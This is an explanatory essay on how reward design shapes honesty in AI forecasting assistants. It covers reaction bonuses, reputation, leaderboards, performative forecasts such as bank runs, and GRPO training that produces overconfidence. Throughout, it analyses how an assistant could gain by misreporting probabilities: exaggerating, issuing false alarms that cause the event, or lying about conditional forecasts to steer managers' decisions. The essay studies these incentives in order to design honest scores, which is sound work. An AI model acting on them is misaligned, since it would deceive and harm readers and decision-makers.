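Bob may also be unsure whether Alice has an outside interest at all. In the first example, Alice would publish 64% if she had a good signal and no outside interest, but she would also publish 64% if she had a bad signal and an outside interest. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that full disclosure is then impossible if the outside payment is large enough, even if Bob knows the exact probability that she has an interest. A developer who rewards an AI for its audience's reaction should therefore publish the reward. Readers may still not learn everything, because there can also be equilibria in which Alice publishes the same forecast whatever her signal.

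Chen, Gao and colleagues cite less alarming evidence from real and experimental markets. Before the 1999 Berlin state elections, a party urged its members to buy its own contracts in an election market, which moved the price only temporarily. In a laboratory experiment by Hanson and others, half of the traders earned more if prices were high, but the others traded against them and prices stayed accurate. An audience that takes the assistant's forecasts at face value does not counteract distortions as those traders did.

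### Forecasting for a reputation

An assistant can benefit from looking well informed even without a bonus. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study forecasters whose audience judges their talent after the outcome is known, by how good their private information seems to have been.

The assistant's honest forecast of $104 is a compromise between the public's $100 and private evidence pointing to $106.67. Readers who expect honesty can work backwards from $104 to $106.67. But the assistant's best guess is that the price will be $104, so it would look most talented if readers believed its private evidence had pointed to $104. It can create that impression by publishing $102.40, as an honest forecaster with such evidence would. It then revises the public's forecast by $2.40 instead of $4, which is 40% too little.

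Readers who know about this incentive won't take $102.40 at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium then fully reveals the information of a forecaster who cares only about seeming skilled. The forecasts are less precise than they could be, and so less useful, but they aren't biased towards the public estimate.

The assistant has less incentive to stay close to the public estimate when the public knows little. If the public's variance were 100 instead of 10, the same private evidence would lead the assistant to shrink its revision by only about 6%. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into Crystal Balls* likewise found in a laboratory experiment that people reported more truthfully when uncertainty was greater. They were also more truthful when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth, so an audience's trust doesn't necessarily encourage people to shade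 their reports.

A forecaster who has already published something can also protect its reputation by repeating itself. Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, models two experts who each answer a yes-or-no question twice, receiving new evidence in between. Able experts have better evidence both times. Once the outcome is known, the market pays each expert according to how likely that expert is to be able.

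The market has good reason to prefer experts who were right from the start. In one of Lukyanov's settings, 40% of experts are able. If all experts followed their latest evidence, one who was right both times would have a 60% chance of being able, compared with 28% for one who was wrong at first and then right. Able experts follow new evidence that contradicts their first answer, because that evidence is usually right. Less able experts sometimes ignore it and repeat their first answer. In this setting, they do so 22% to 25% of the time if they hear nothing about a colleague's answer, and 53% to 55% if they learn that the colleague's first answer agreed with theirs.

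Paying for accuracy seems the obvious remedy, but it can make this worse. Suppose an expert receives a bonus β if its final answer is correct. When new evidence contradicts its first answer, repeating that answer changes its expected bonus by

β(λ − η)/(λ + η).

Here η measures how strongly the expert's conflicting evidence favours the new answer over the old, and λ measures how strongly the colleague's answer supports the old one. For the less able expert in this setting, η is 1.36. Without feedback from the colleague, λ is 1 and the old answer has a 42% chance of being right, so the bonus encourages the expert to revise it. If the colleague agreed, λ is 1.94 and the old answer has a 59% chance of being right, so the bonus encourages the expert to repeat it.

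In this case the expert makes the best use of its evidence, but the person relying on the answers loses information. That person will see the colleague's answer anyway and needs to know that the expert's new evidence pointed the other way. By Lukyanov's formula, if experts cared only about being correct, hiding the colleague's answer until the expert has revised would produce about 2.2 more correct decisions per hundred than showing it.

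This problem depends partly on the yes-or-no format. An assistant that published honest probabilities would lower its forecast from 70% to 59% in the same situation, so readers would see that the new evidence counted against the event. Lukyanov notes that applying the results to probability scores would need a separate analysis. A developer who turns forecasts into recommendations, such as "ship now" or "wait", brings back the yes-or-no format and the same problem.

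How much a reputation distorts forecasts also depends on how the forecaster values influence. Suppose readers weight forecasters by past accuracy, multiplying each one's weight by the probability it gave to the actual outcome and then rescaling. Ban and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Bayarri and DeGroot that honesty is optimal in this case only for a forecaster that values the logarithm of its weight. Apart from the rescaling, each outcome changes that logarithm by the forecaster's log score. A forecaster that has little weight and values the weight itself does best by publishing 100% whenever its belief is higher than the consensus.

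### When only the top forecaster gets attention

Reputation can also depend on rank, since users may consult only the assistant at the top of a leaderboard. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) covers reputation, competition and bias in a single model, and a commercial assistant could easily face all three.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so it believes it has a 20% chance of winning. If it publishes slightly more than 90% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so it believes it has an 80% chance of winning.

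Publishing just over 90% lowers the first forecaster's expected log score by 0.044 and raises its chance of winning by 60 percentage points. If it expects the other to publish 90%, the bonus for finishing first only has to exceed 0.074 to make the exaggeration worthwhile. Witkowski and colleagues cite work by Lichtendahl and Winkler, who found that forecasters rewarded for both score and rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

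The winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a data science platform, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then looked for the entry most likely to win a prize.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's first model, concern for reputation pulls forecasts towards the consensus, whereas competition pushes them away from it. In their model of a winner-takes-all contest with very many forecasters, each forecaster gives too much weight to private evidence, because fewer rivals will share the prize if an unusual forecast proves right. They cite studies of professional forecasters whose errors fit this exaggeration better than shading towards the consensus.

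Witkowski and colleagues mention a model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. They add that better methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averaging and can make use of honest reports. A reader who sees only the top-ranked assistant's forecast can't benefit from averaging.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly best, because the rule has only finitely many possible results while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities. They propose a lottery instead. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between their own score and the other's. In the example above, using the quadratic score, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if both are honest. Publishing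 91% would reduce this to 49.9%.

With only one question, the lottery barely favours the better forecaster. A second version holds a separate lottery for each of many independent questions and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, so the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. Both versions need scores with upper and lower limits. To use the log score, a developer would have to restrict forecasts, for instance to between 1% and 99%, and then rescale the scores to between 0 and 1.

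### Dropping, capping or separating the bonus

Dropping the reaction reward makes the honest forecast best again for a single revision. But the bias can return if the company compares several versions of the assistant and keeps whichever attracts the most users, because this selects for audience reactions even though the reward no longer includes them.

A developer can't remove an interest that comes from outside, such as the vaccine manufacturer's sales, but *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensation that offsets the expert's stake in the decision. For example, if an expert gains w from each unit of probability, the developer could deduct w. In a market with several experts, full compensation removes any incentive to misreport, but it may be very expensive and requires the developer to know what each expert stands to gain. Huang and Shoham point out in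 *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2014) that compensation doesn't work on a manipulator who is indifferent to profit or loss in the market.

Capping the reaction payment limits the exaggeration but can destroy information. Suppose the developer pays for movement at w = 1 but pays nothing extra for movement beyond $4. The commodity assistant is honest about revisions of $4 or more, but it still overstates revisions below $2.40 by two thirds and reports everything from $2.40 to $4 as $4. Readers who see a reported revision of $4 can't recover the honest one, even if they know the rule. At w = 2.5, the assistant reports every honest revision between zero and $4 as $4.

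Huang and Shoham instead cap how far each trader can move the forecast in one turn. They study a manipulator that cares only about raising the final probability. Traders who know about the manipulator ignore it. If the traders suspect nothing, the manipulator pretends to have the most favourable signal possible, and they believe it. If they are unsure, it varies its claims among several favourable signals, because always making the strongest claim could give it away.

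With a cap, the manipulator usually needs more turns than the honest traders to express its extreme claim, so the organiser can stop the market once all traders but one have revealed their signals. In Huang and Shoham's simulations of unsuspecting traders, small caps sometimes cut the error to a tenth of what it would have been if trading had continued. The method helps less when honest traders also tend to have very favourable signals, because the manipulator then doesn't stand out.

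The improvement comes from stopping early, since the cap alone only delays the manipulator. For a single assistant whose audience takes its forecasts at face value, a cap would mainly delay honest news. With a limit of five percentage points per revision, the port assistant would need six revisions to move its readers from 30% to 60%.

The third option is to reward a reaction that doesn't depend on the forecast. The developer could count the people who open a forecast before they see the number, or ask readers to rate the explanation with the number hidden. The reward is then the same whatever probability the assistant publishes, so it doesn't affect which probability is best. An explanation may still reveal the number, though, and readers could then give higher ratings to conclusions they prefer. *Evidence Markets* (2026) similarly adjusts the scale of the log score according to the evidence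 a trader submits. A trader who adds no useful evidence keeps the previous trader's scale. If the scale depends on the quality of the evidence and not on the published probability, the honest probability still has the highest expected score.

The assistant can still seek attention in other ways. If it chooses its own questions, it will favour popular ones over important ones. If the developer rewards it for every visit, the assistant will publish trivial revisions to bring readers back.

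If the developer multiplies the score by the number of readers and counts them after the outcome is known, the weight on the score again depends on the outcome. Suppose three times as many people read the port forecast if the strike happens, because it becomes national news. An assistant that believes the chance of a strike is 60% maximizes its expected score by publishing 82%. Counting readers before the outcome is known avoids this, provided the published number doesn't affect the count.

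## Allowing for forecasts that change the outcome

So far, the assistant's forecast has had no effect on the event it describes, but performative forecasts change the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, so a high probability makes a run more likely. Other performative forecasts make the event less likely, like the strike forecast that prompted a better offer from the port's managers.

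In this setting an honest forecast has to be correct after people have read it. Let f(r) be the chance of a bank run once the newspaper has published a forecast of r. A forecast is self-consistent (also called a fixed point) if f(r) = r. The example from Oesterheld and colleagues has three such forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper publishes 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 90%, enough depositors panic that the chance is 90%.

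A self-consistent forecast always exists if f is continuous, but there may be none if f has a jump. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. Then no forecast is correct, because any forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak, and the outbreak happens after any other forecast.

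People respond to AI predictions, at least in experiments. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) let participants take one box, which held either $3 or nothing, or take it together with a second box that held $1. They told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put the $3 in the first box only if it expected them to take that box alone. Because the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more, but 41% of participants took only one, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In a later study, participants played five rounds against an "AI" that made the same prediction every time, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Money probably explains much of this rise, because people who took the single box against a prediction of "both" found it empty each time.

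A self-fulfilling forecast can be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry.

### Two scores, two opposite lies

Suppose depositors start at 5%, and every percentage point by which the forecast moves them changes the real chance of a run by half a point:

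f(r) = 0.05 + 0.5(r − 0.05).

The only self-consistent forecast is 5%. The assistant has no news, so an honest one would repeat that figure.

A proper score makes honesty the best strategy when the probability is fixed. Here the assistant's forecast can change the probability, and its expected score is higher when the outcome is nearly certain. An honest forecast has an expected log score of −0.20 at 5% and −0.06 at 1%. An assistant that earns the plain log score therefore does best by publishing 0.9%, which lowers the true chance of a run to 2.9% but understates it by a factor of more than three.

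Paying for the change in log score adds a second problem. The developer subtracts the score of the old 5% forecast, and that score now depends on what the assistant publishes. The old forecast scores −3.00 if a run happens and −0.05 if it doesn't, so the assistant can raise its own expected pay by making a run more likely. In effect, it receives a bonus of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 times the true chance of a run. This resembles the payment for a higher probability in the previous section, but here the developer didn't intend it.

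| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected log score | Expected change in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 2.9% | −0.148 | −0.010 |
| 5% (honest) | 5% | −0.199 | 0 |
| 20% | 12.5% | −0.396 | +0.023 |
| 50% | 27.5% | −0.693 | +0.168 |
| 78% | 41.5% | −0.989 | +0.284 |
| 95% | 50% | −1.524 | 0 |

The change in log score is highest at a forecast of about 78%, which raises the true chance of a run to 41%. That forecast is 36 percentage points too high, whereas the plain log score led to one that was 2 points too low. The expected reward also keeps rising as the forecast increases from 0% to 78%, so an assistant that learns by small adjustments won't stop at the honest forecast.

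The bonus depends on how likely the audience first thought a run was. At 50%, the bonus disappears because the old forecast gets the same score whether or not the run happens. At 95%, it changes sign, and the assistant gains by preventing the run. The assistant earns a larger reward for outcomes the audience thought unlikely, so if it can influence events, it has a reason to bring those outcomes about.

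How much influence is dangerous? Let a be the share of the audience's movement that carries over to the event, which is 0.5 above. If the audience starts at the self-consistent forecast m, the expected change in log score is

a KL(r, m) − (1 − a) KL(m, r).

The first divergence is what the assistant would earn if its forecast were completely self-fulfilling, and the second is what it would lose if its forecast had no effect. With m at 5%, an assistant without news does best by repeating 5% when a is below about 0.37, but earns more from a false alarm when a is higher. An assistant with real news exaggerates it at any positive a, though only slightly when a is small.

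Requiring self-consistency wouldn't remove the problem. In the example with three self-consistent forecasts, suppose depositors initially put the chance of a run at 10%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both correct once published, and both have an expected log score of −0.33. But the expected change in log score is zero for the 10% forecast and 1.76 for the 90% forecast, which makes a run likely.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) finds a similar incentive among traders who control the result. Alice and Bob trade in turn, then each cast a vote, and their contract pays the average of the two votes. The price starts at 50%. If Alice raises it, she will vote yes. If she stops at or below 80%, Bob raises the price to 100% and votes yes too. If she goes to 90%, Bob would earn only 0.11 by voting yes, but he can earn 0.51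 by voting no and returning the price to 50%, which matches the split vote. When Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice therefore stops at exactly 80% or 20%, depending only on which way she thinks he leans, so her price reveals little of what she knows.

### How large the error can get

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for smooth scores and typical smooth f, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never self-consistent. They also prove a limit on its error, the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The limit depends on the steepness of f, which is the most the true chance can change per point of change in the forecast. For the log score on a yes-or-no question, the error is at most about 0.22 times the steepness. In the bank example, where the steepness is 0.5, the error is at most about 11 percentage points.

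The same theorem covers the change in log score, because subtracting a fixed baseline from a proper score leaves it proper. But the limit is much looser. When the audience's starting belief is 5%, the limit is 81% of the steepness, or about 40 percentage points, and it loosens further as that belief approaches zero.

A small gap between the forecast and the resulting probability can also hide a large distortion, because almost any forecast nearly fulfils itself if f is steep enough. Oesterheld and colleagues construct cases in which the only self-consistent forecast is 80% but the assistant does best by publishing something close to zero. Its record would still look well calibrated afterwards.

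For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows the maximum steepness can make the gap as small as she likes by replacing the log score with one whose penalty for a small misreport grows in proportion to e^(Kr), where r is the reported probability. The gap then stays below that steepness divided by K. Keeping it to one percentage point in the bank example requires a K of 50. A small error near 67% is then penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%, so a model trained on this score might learn very little about lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every score with such a guarantee, the penalties for small misreports vary exponentially.

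The replacement score also rewards some self-consistent forecasts more than others. In the bank example with three of them, it rewards 90% most, the forecast that brings about a run. The mirror image of the score rewards 10% most, so the developer needs to know beforehand which outcome is worse. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random settings with five outcomes under the quadratic score. The highest-scoring forecast missed the true distribution by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

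They also consider changing how the assistant learns. If the developer nudges each forecast towards the outcome that occurred, treating that outcome as given, the forecast can settle only where it is self-consistent. The baseline is then constant again, so the plain log score and the change in log score produce the same nudge. If the developer instead lets the assistant try different forecasts and reinforces whichever earned most, the assistant will learn to publish 78%. Nudging isn't directed at any particular self-consistent forecast, but it can still end at a bad one. In the bank example with three self-consistent forecasts, it moves the forecast to 10% from any start below 60% and to 90% from any start above that. As with reaction rewards, choosing between trained versions by their total score would bring back the incentive.

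### Paying a fixed fee and auditing

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies two ways a forecast might change the odds. Under what Chan calls drift, the true chance moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the bank example with a single self-consistent forecast. Under reversion, a confident forecast pulls the true chance back towards 50%, for instance because supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. Chan proves that in both cases the original probability is not the best report under a strictly proper score, unless it is 0%, 50% or 100%, and forecasters are led to exaggerate under drift and hedge under reversion.

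Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed fee and fining those whom an audit catches misreporting. If the chance of getting caught rises with the size of the misreport, and only an honest report carries no risk, forecasters do best by reporting honestly. The fee has to replace the score completely. Suppose the developer keeps the quadratic score in the bank example and adds an expected fine of five times the squared misreport. By Chan's formula, the assistant then publishes 0.5% instead of 5%. With a fine ten times as large, it publishes about 4.5%.

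An auditor has to know something about the true probability, and a developer with that knowledge has less need of a forecaster. Chan also points out that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. The audit can reward a forecast that publication makes inaccurate. Under reversion, a candidate with an original 90% chance has only a 64% chance once the newspaper publishes 90%. The fixed fee still encourages the assistant to publish 90%, although about 78% would serve readers better because it would remain accurate once published.

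### Forecasting the result of each action

A strike forecast changes the chance of a strike by changing what somebody does. The assistant could therefore give a separate forecast for each action the port's managers might take, such as a 50% chance of a strike if they offer a pay rise and 75% if they offer a bonus. In the Covid example, the forecast "a large outbreak without distancing, none with it" is correct whatever officials decide.

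Boeken and colleagues prove that such a conditional forecast has a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. These are strong requirements, and conditioning on the managers' offer isn't enough if the union also reads the forecast and hardens its demands. A bank run meets the requirements even less well, because the readers' own withdrawals are the event being forecast.

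The assistant may also lie about actions to steer the choice between them. If it is honest, the managers offer the pay rise, and its 50% forecast has an expected log score of −0.69. If it instead claims that the pay rise carries an 80% risk of a strike, the managers offer the bonus, and its honest 75% forecast has an expected score of −0.56. The false 80% is never tested, because the managers don't offer the pay rise. The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm. Paying for the change in log score gives the same incentive if the managers started at 50% for both offers. The assistant's expected reward would then be zero if they offered the pay rise and 0.13 if they offered the bonus.

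Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't prevent this across all the ways an audience might respond. One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, which gives it a reason to recommend the best action. A small additional reward for accuracy then keeps the forecast for that action honest. The developer has to assign a value to every outcome and keep the accuracy reward too small to outweigh the difference between any two actions. If the managers' expected benefit from any two actions always differs by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy reward can vary by at most 0.1. The log score would again need limits and rescaling first.

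Their other solution is to penalise only the gap between the forecast and the true chance. This requires several outcomes that follow the same forecast. Suppose two similar banks have customers who read the same number r, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a bank that suffers a run and 0 for one that doesn't. In this case their estimator for the quadratic score reduces to a simple product:

(y₁ − r)(y₂ − r).

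If the two outcomes are independent, this penalty averages (f(r) − r)². The assistant can't reduce it by making events more predictable, and the penalty doesn't involve a baseline. In the first bank example, the average penalty is zero for the honest 5% forecast and 0.13 for the false alarm of 78%.

Independent outcomes are hard to find where they matter most, since a run on one bank often spreads to the next. If the two outcomes are related, the assistant would also gain by making them less closely related. If an event is unique, the developer has no second outcome. And when several forecasts are self-consistent, all of them have a penalty of zero, so the assistant has no reason to avoid the one that causes a run.

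### Competing forecasters

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, keeps the conditional forecasts but asks two forecasters for them. Each earns the score of its own forecast for the action taken, minus the other's score. Steering the managers towards a more predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it.

The managers also need a rule for when the forecasts disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, they believe the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both forecasters claim that the pay rise carries an 80% risk of a strike. Either can switch to the honest 50%, which leads the managers to offer the pay rise, and expect to beat the other by 0.22. Now suppose both claim that the bonus carries a 40% risk, when the honest figure is 75%. Either can switch to 75% and expect to win by 0.25, because the managers still believe the other forecaster and offer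 the bonus. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the managers therefore choose the best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions need not be exact. Hudson also proves that any symmetric score (one that treats all outcomes alike) with this guarantee must be zero-sum, so a developer is unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

The list of actions has to be detailed, because an assistant that forecasts only how much someone would enjoy each restaurant can still influence which dish they order. Hudson shows that the managers can search a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half, so a thousand options need about ten comparisons.

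Competition without conditional forecasts gives weaker protection. Suppose two forecasters each give a single probability of a bank run, and the newspaper publishes the average. If one honestly says 5%, the other is rewarded exactly by the change in log score from a 5% baseline, but it controls only half of the published number. A false alarm then increases its expected reward once the steepness of f exceeds about 0.75, compared with 0.37 for a single forecaster.

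The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If they have different evidence, one may be reliably better than the other, and Hudson does not prove the theorem for that case. Managers who always believe the more favourable forecast would also tend to choose actions that one forecaster has overrated by mistake. Hudson's practical answer is to use two slightly different predictions from the same model, which share nearly all their information.

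Hudson tested this in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, where training let the models exploit their effect on the decision. Models trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under the zero-sum score, both accuracy and results kept improving. In models that had already learned to manipulate, training with two differing predictions reduced manipulation faster and more fully than only removing the incentive. Hudson has not yet tested the method on real-world data.

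## Turning the score into a training signal

So far we have assumed that the assistant already maximises its reward. A language model has to learn to do that, and the calculations used in training can remove a proper score's incentive for honesty before any reader sees a forecast.

The usual method is reinforcement learning on resolved questions, whose outcomes the developer already knows. For a question such as whether a central bank cut interest rates in March, the developer gives the model only news from before some date ahead of the decision and has it attempt the forecast several times, separately. The developer then scores each attempt against the outcome. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning and the number in attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to repeat the rest. The further an attempt's score is from the average, the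 larger the adjustment.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a forecasting system this way in the Forecast-Dojo environment. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, and used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Each event has several forecast dates, giving 3,965 event-date pairs. On each date the model can search a news archive that stops at that date, read articles and run calculations before it gives a probability to every possible outcome. It makes 16 attempts at each forecast. All the events happened after the model's release in July 2025, so it can't have memorised the answers.

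Training on past events also removes an incentive described in the previous section. Nothing the model writes about last March can change what happened, so training can't teach it that a false alarm can earn a high score by causing a bank run. But forecasts of past events have no readers, so a developer who wants to reward impact needs a substitute for an audience, such as recorded market prices or simulated readers.

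### Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model makes three forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90% from the same evidence. The table shows each forecast's log score minus the group's average, first for each outcome and then averaged over both. The last column divides these differences by the group's standard deviation before averaging.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing |
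|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.31 | +0.71 | −0.004 | −0.58 |
| 70% | +0.03 | +0.20 | +0.079 | +0.17 |
| 90% | +0.28 | −0.90 | −0.075 | +0.41 |

Subtracting the average lowers all three scores by the same amount, so the honest forecast still scores highest. Ye and colleagues prove that the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of attempts. It shrinks because the average that the algorithm subtracts from each score includes that score. With 16 attempts, the update is about 6% smaller.

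The division comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics problems. Dividing puts the rewards for every question on the same scale, but in the example it also makes 90% the forecast that training reinforces most. The three scores are close together when the event happens, so dividing by their small spread enlarges the reward for overconfidence. When it doesn't happen, dividing shrinks the penalty because the scores are far apart.

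Ye and colleagues work out what the division does to the target. If outcome k has true probability q(k), and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the scores when k occurs, then with large groups the update pushes the model towards probabilities proportional to

q(k)/σ(k).

If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the spreads are 0.1 and 0.3, dividing each probability by its spread gives 7 and 1. The model's target for the first outcome is then 7/8, or 87.5%, instead of 70%. The division leaves the target unchanged only if the spreads are equal for all outcomes.

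The distortion continues past 87.5% because the spreads change as the forecasts move. Suppose the attempts cluster closely around some forecast r. Under any smooth proper score for a yes-or-no question, a slightly higher forecast gains an amount proportional to 1 − r if the event happens and loses an amount proportional to r if it doesn't. The gain and loss balance on average only when r is the true chance. But the spread for each outcome is proportional to the same amount as the gain or loss, so dividing by it makes the gain and loss equal in size. The forecast then drifts upwards whenever the event is more likely than not, however high it already is.

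Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this drift in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability, and trained a minimal model that could answer anything from 1% to 99%. With a log-score reward and standard GRPO, the model learned to say 99% for every category above 50% and 1% for every category below. They measured calibration error by grouping forecasts by stated probability and averaging the gap between that probability and how often the events happened. The error was 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division.

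They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 when the algorithm divided by the spread and 0.036 when it didn't. Two other common algorithms that don't divide by the spread had similarly low errors of 0.038 and 0.040. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, because overconfidence moves a forecast further from 50% without changing which side it is on.

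Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with their much larger system and questions that often had more than two possible answers. They trained with and without the division on both the Brier score and the log score, and kept everything else the same. Their Brier score is a penalty that sums the squared errors over all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2. The table shows results after 39 training steps.

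| Reward in training | Brier penalty, divided | Brier penalty, not divided | Log score, divided | Log score, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

About half of the Brier gap in the first row comes from unusable answers, which get the maximum penalty of 2. There were 121 among 3,188 forecasts with the division and three without it. The two models trained on the log score had similarly few unusable answers (10 and 13), so the gap between them reflects worse probabilities. The share of questions on which the model gave the correct option the highest probability didn't differ significantly in either comparison.

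When a question has several possible outcomes, dividing by the spread can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between options, although in these runs it made the model overconfident. The proof assumes that every attempt sees the same evidence, but in practice 16 attempts may run 16 different searches. The experiments suggest that the simple fix works anyway, and it requires nothing extra.

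### Five proper scores and five different forecasters

All strictly proper scores have the same best report, but a model that trains for a limited time may never reach it, and the scores differ in how strongly they correct errors along the way. If the true chance is 50% and the model reports 55%, the error worsens the average log score by 0.0050. If the true chance is 5% and the model reports 10%, the error worsens it by 0.0167, more than three times as much. For a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score worsens by 0.0025 in both cases if it counts only the error on "yes".

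Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether this matters. They trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the reward. For each question the model made eight attempts at a single forecast, and the algorithm subtracted the group average without dividing. The researchers also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, because it trades accuracy for similarity. (Bereket and Leskovec kept a small penalty of this kind and still got good calibration.)

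Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score and two scores from the beta family, which lets a designer choose the range of probabilities where errors are penalized most. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. The table shows results on 965 new questions, with Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale for yes-or-no questions.

| Reward in training | Log score | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
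|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| None (original model) | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 |

Since 28.5% of the events happened, a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have a log score of −0.598 and a Brier penalty of 0.204. The forecaster's calibration error would be zero, so good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. The two rewards that penalise errors at low probabilities most heavily, log and Beta(2,8), gave the best calibration, and the one that concentrates on middle probabilities gave the worst of the five. That fits a set of questions where most answers are "no".

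Most of these figures come from a single training run per reward, but Turtel and colleagues ran log and Brier training with three random seeds each. Calibration error averaged 0.043 for log (range 0.031 to 0.063) and 0.066 for Brier (range 0.059 to 0.073), so the ranges overlapped slightly. The models trained on the log score even had a slightly lower average Brier penalty, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662. A developer therefore has little reason to avoid the log score for fear of unstable training, at least with a limit on extreme losses.

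The two rewards also produced different kinds of error. The researchers estimated that forecasts from Brier training contained more information about the outcome, while those from log training had less noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). An assistant that revises its forecasts should probably put more weight on low noise, because readers would see noise as revisions that no news explains.

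### What a limit on the log score gives up

Turtel et al. and Ye et al. both limit the log score, because one infinite loss would outweigh everything else the model could learn from. The limit weakens the score for extreme probabilities, where it differs most from other scores.

Turtel and colleagues clip each probability to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it, so the worst possible score is about −6.9. An honest forecast still earns the best expected score, but other forecasts can now tie with it. If the model believes an event has a 0.01% chance, it can publish anything from zero to 0.1% and score the same. The model therefore can't learn from this score to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in a million.

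Ye and colleagues instead apply a floor of 0.1% only to the probability of the outcome that occurred. They show that this score isn't proper. Suppose a model estimates that an event has a 0.2% chance. Its expected score is −0.0144 if it reports that estimate and −0.0138 if it reports zero, because zero gets a perfect score when the event doesn't happen and the floor limits the loss when it does. By the same calculation, reporting zero gives the best expected score whenever the model's estimate is below about 0.27%. (Their main system trains on the Brier score, which needs no floor.) A service that warns of rare disasters should therefore clip forecasts at both ends, as Turtel and colleagues do, and set the limit well below the smallest risk it needs to report.

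### What several forecast dates add

AlphaBet's main version had a Brier penalty of 0.626 (95% confidence interval 0.574 to 0.677) on 230 new events, down from 0.731 (0.685 to 0.777) for the original model. The original model did only slightly better than giving every option the same probability, which would score 0.771. The option given the highest probability was correct in 50.5% of events, up from 41.6%. On FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, the penalty fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

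To measure how much the repeated dates helped, Ye and colleagues trained another version on one date per event, spread evenly across early, middle and late. It scored 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was largest for early forecasts. It was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

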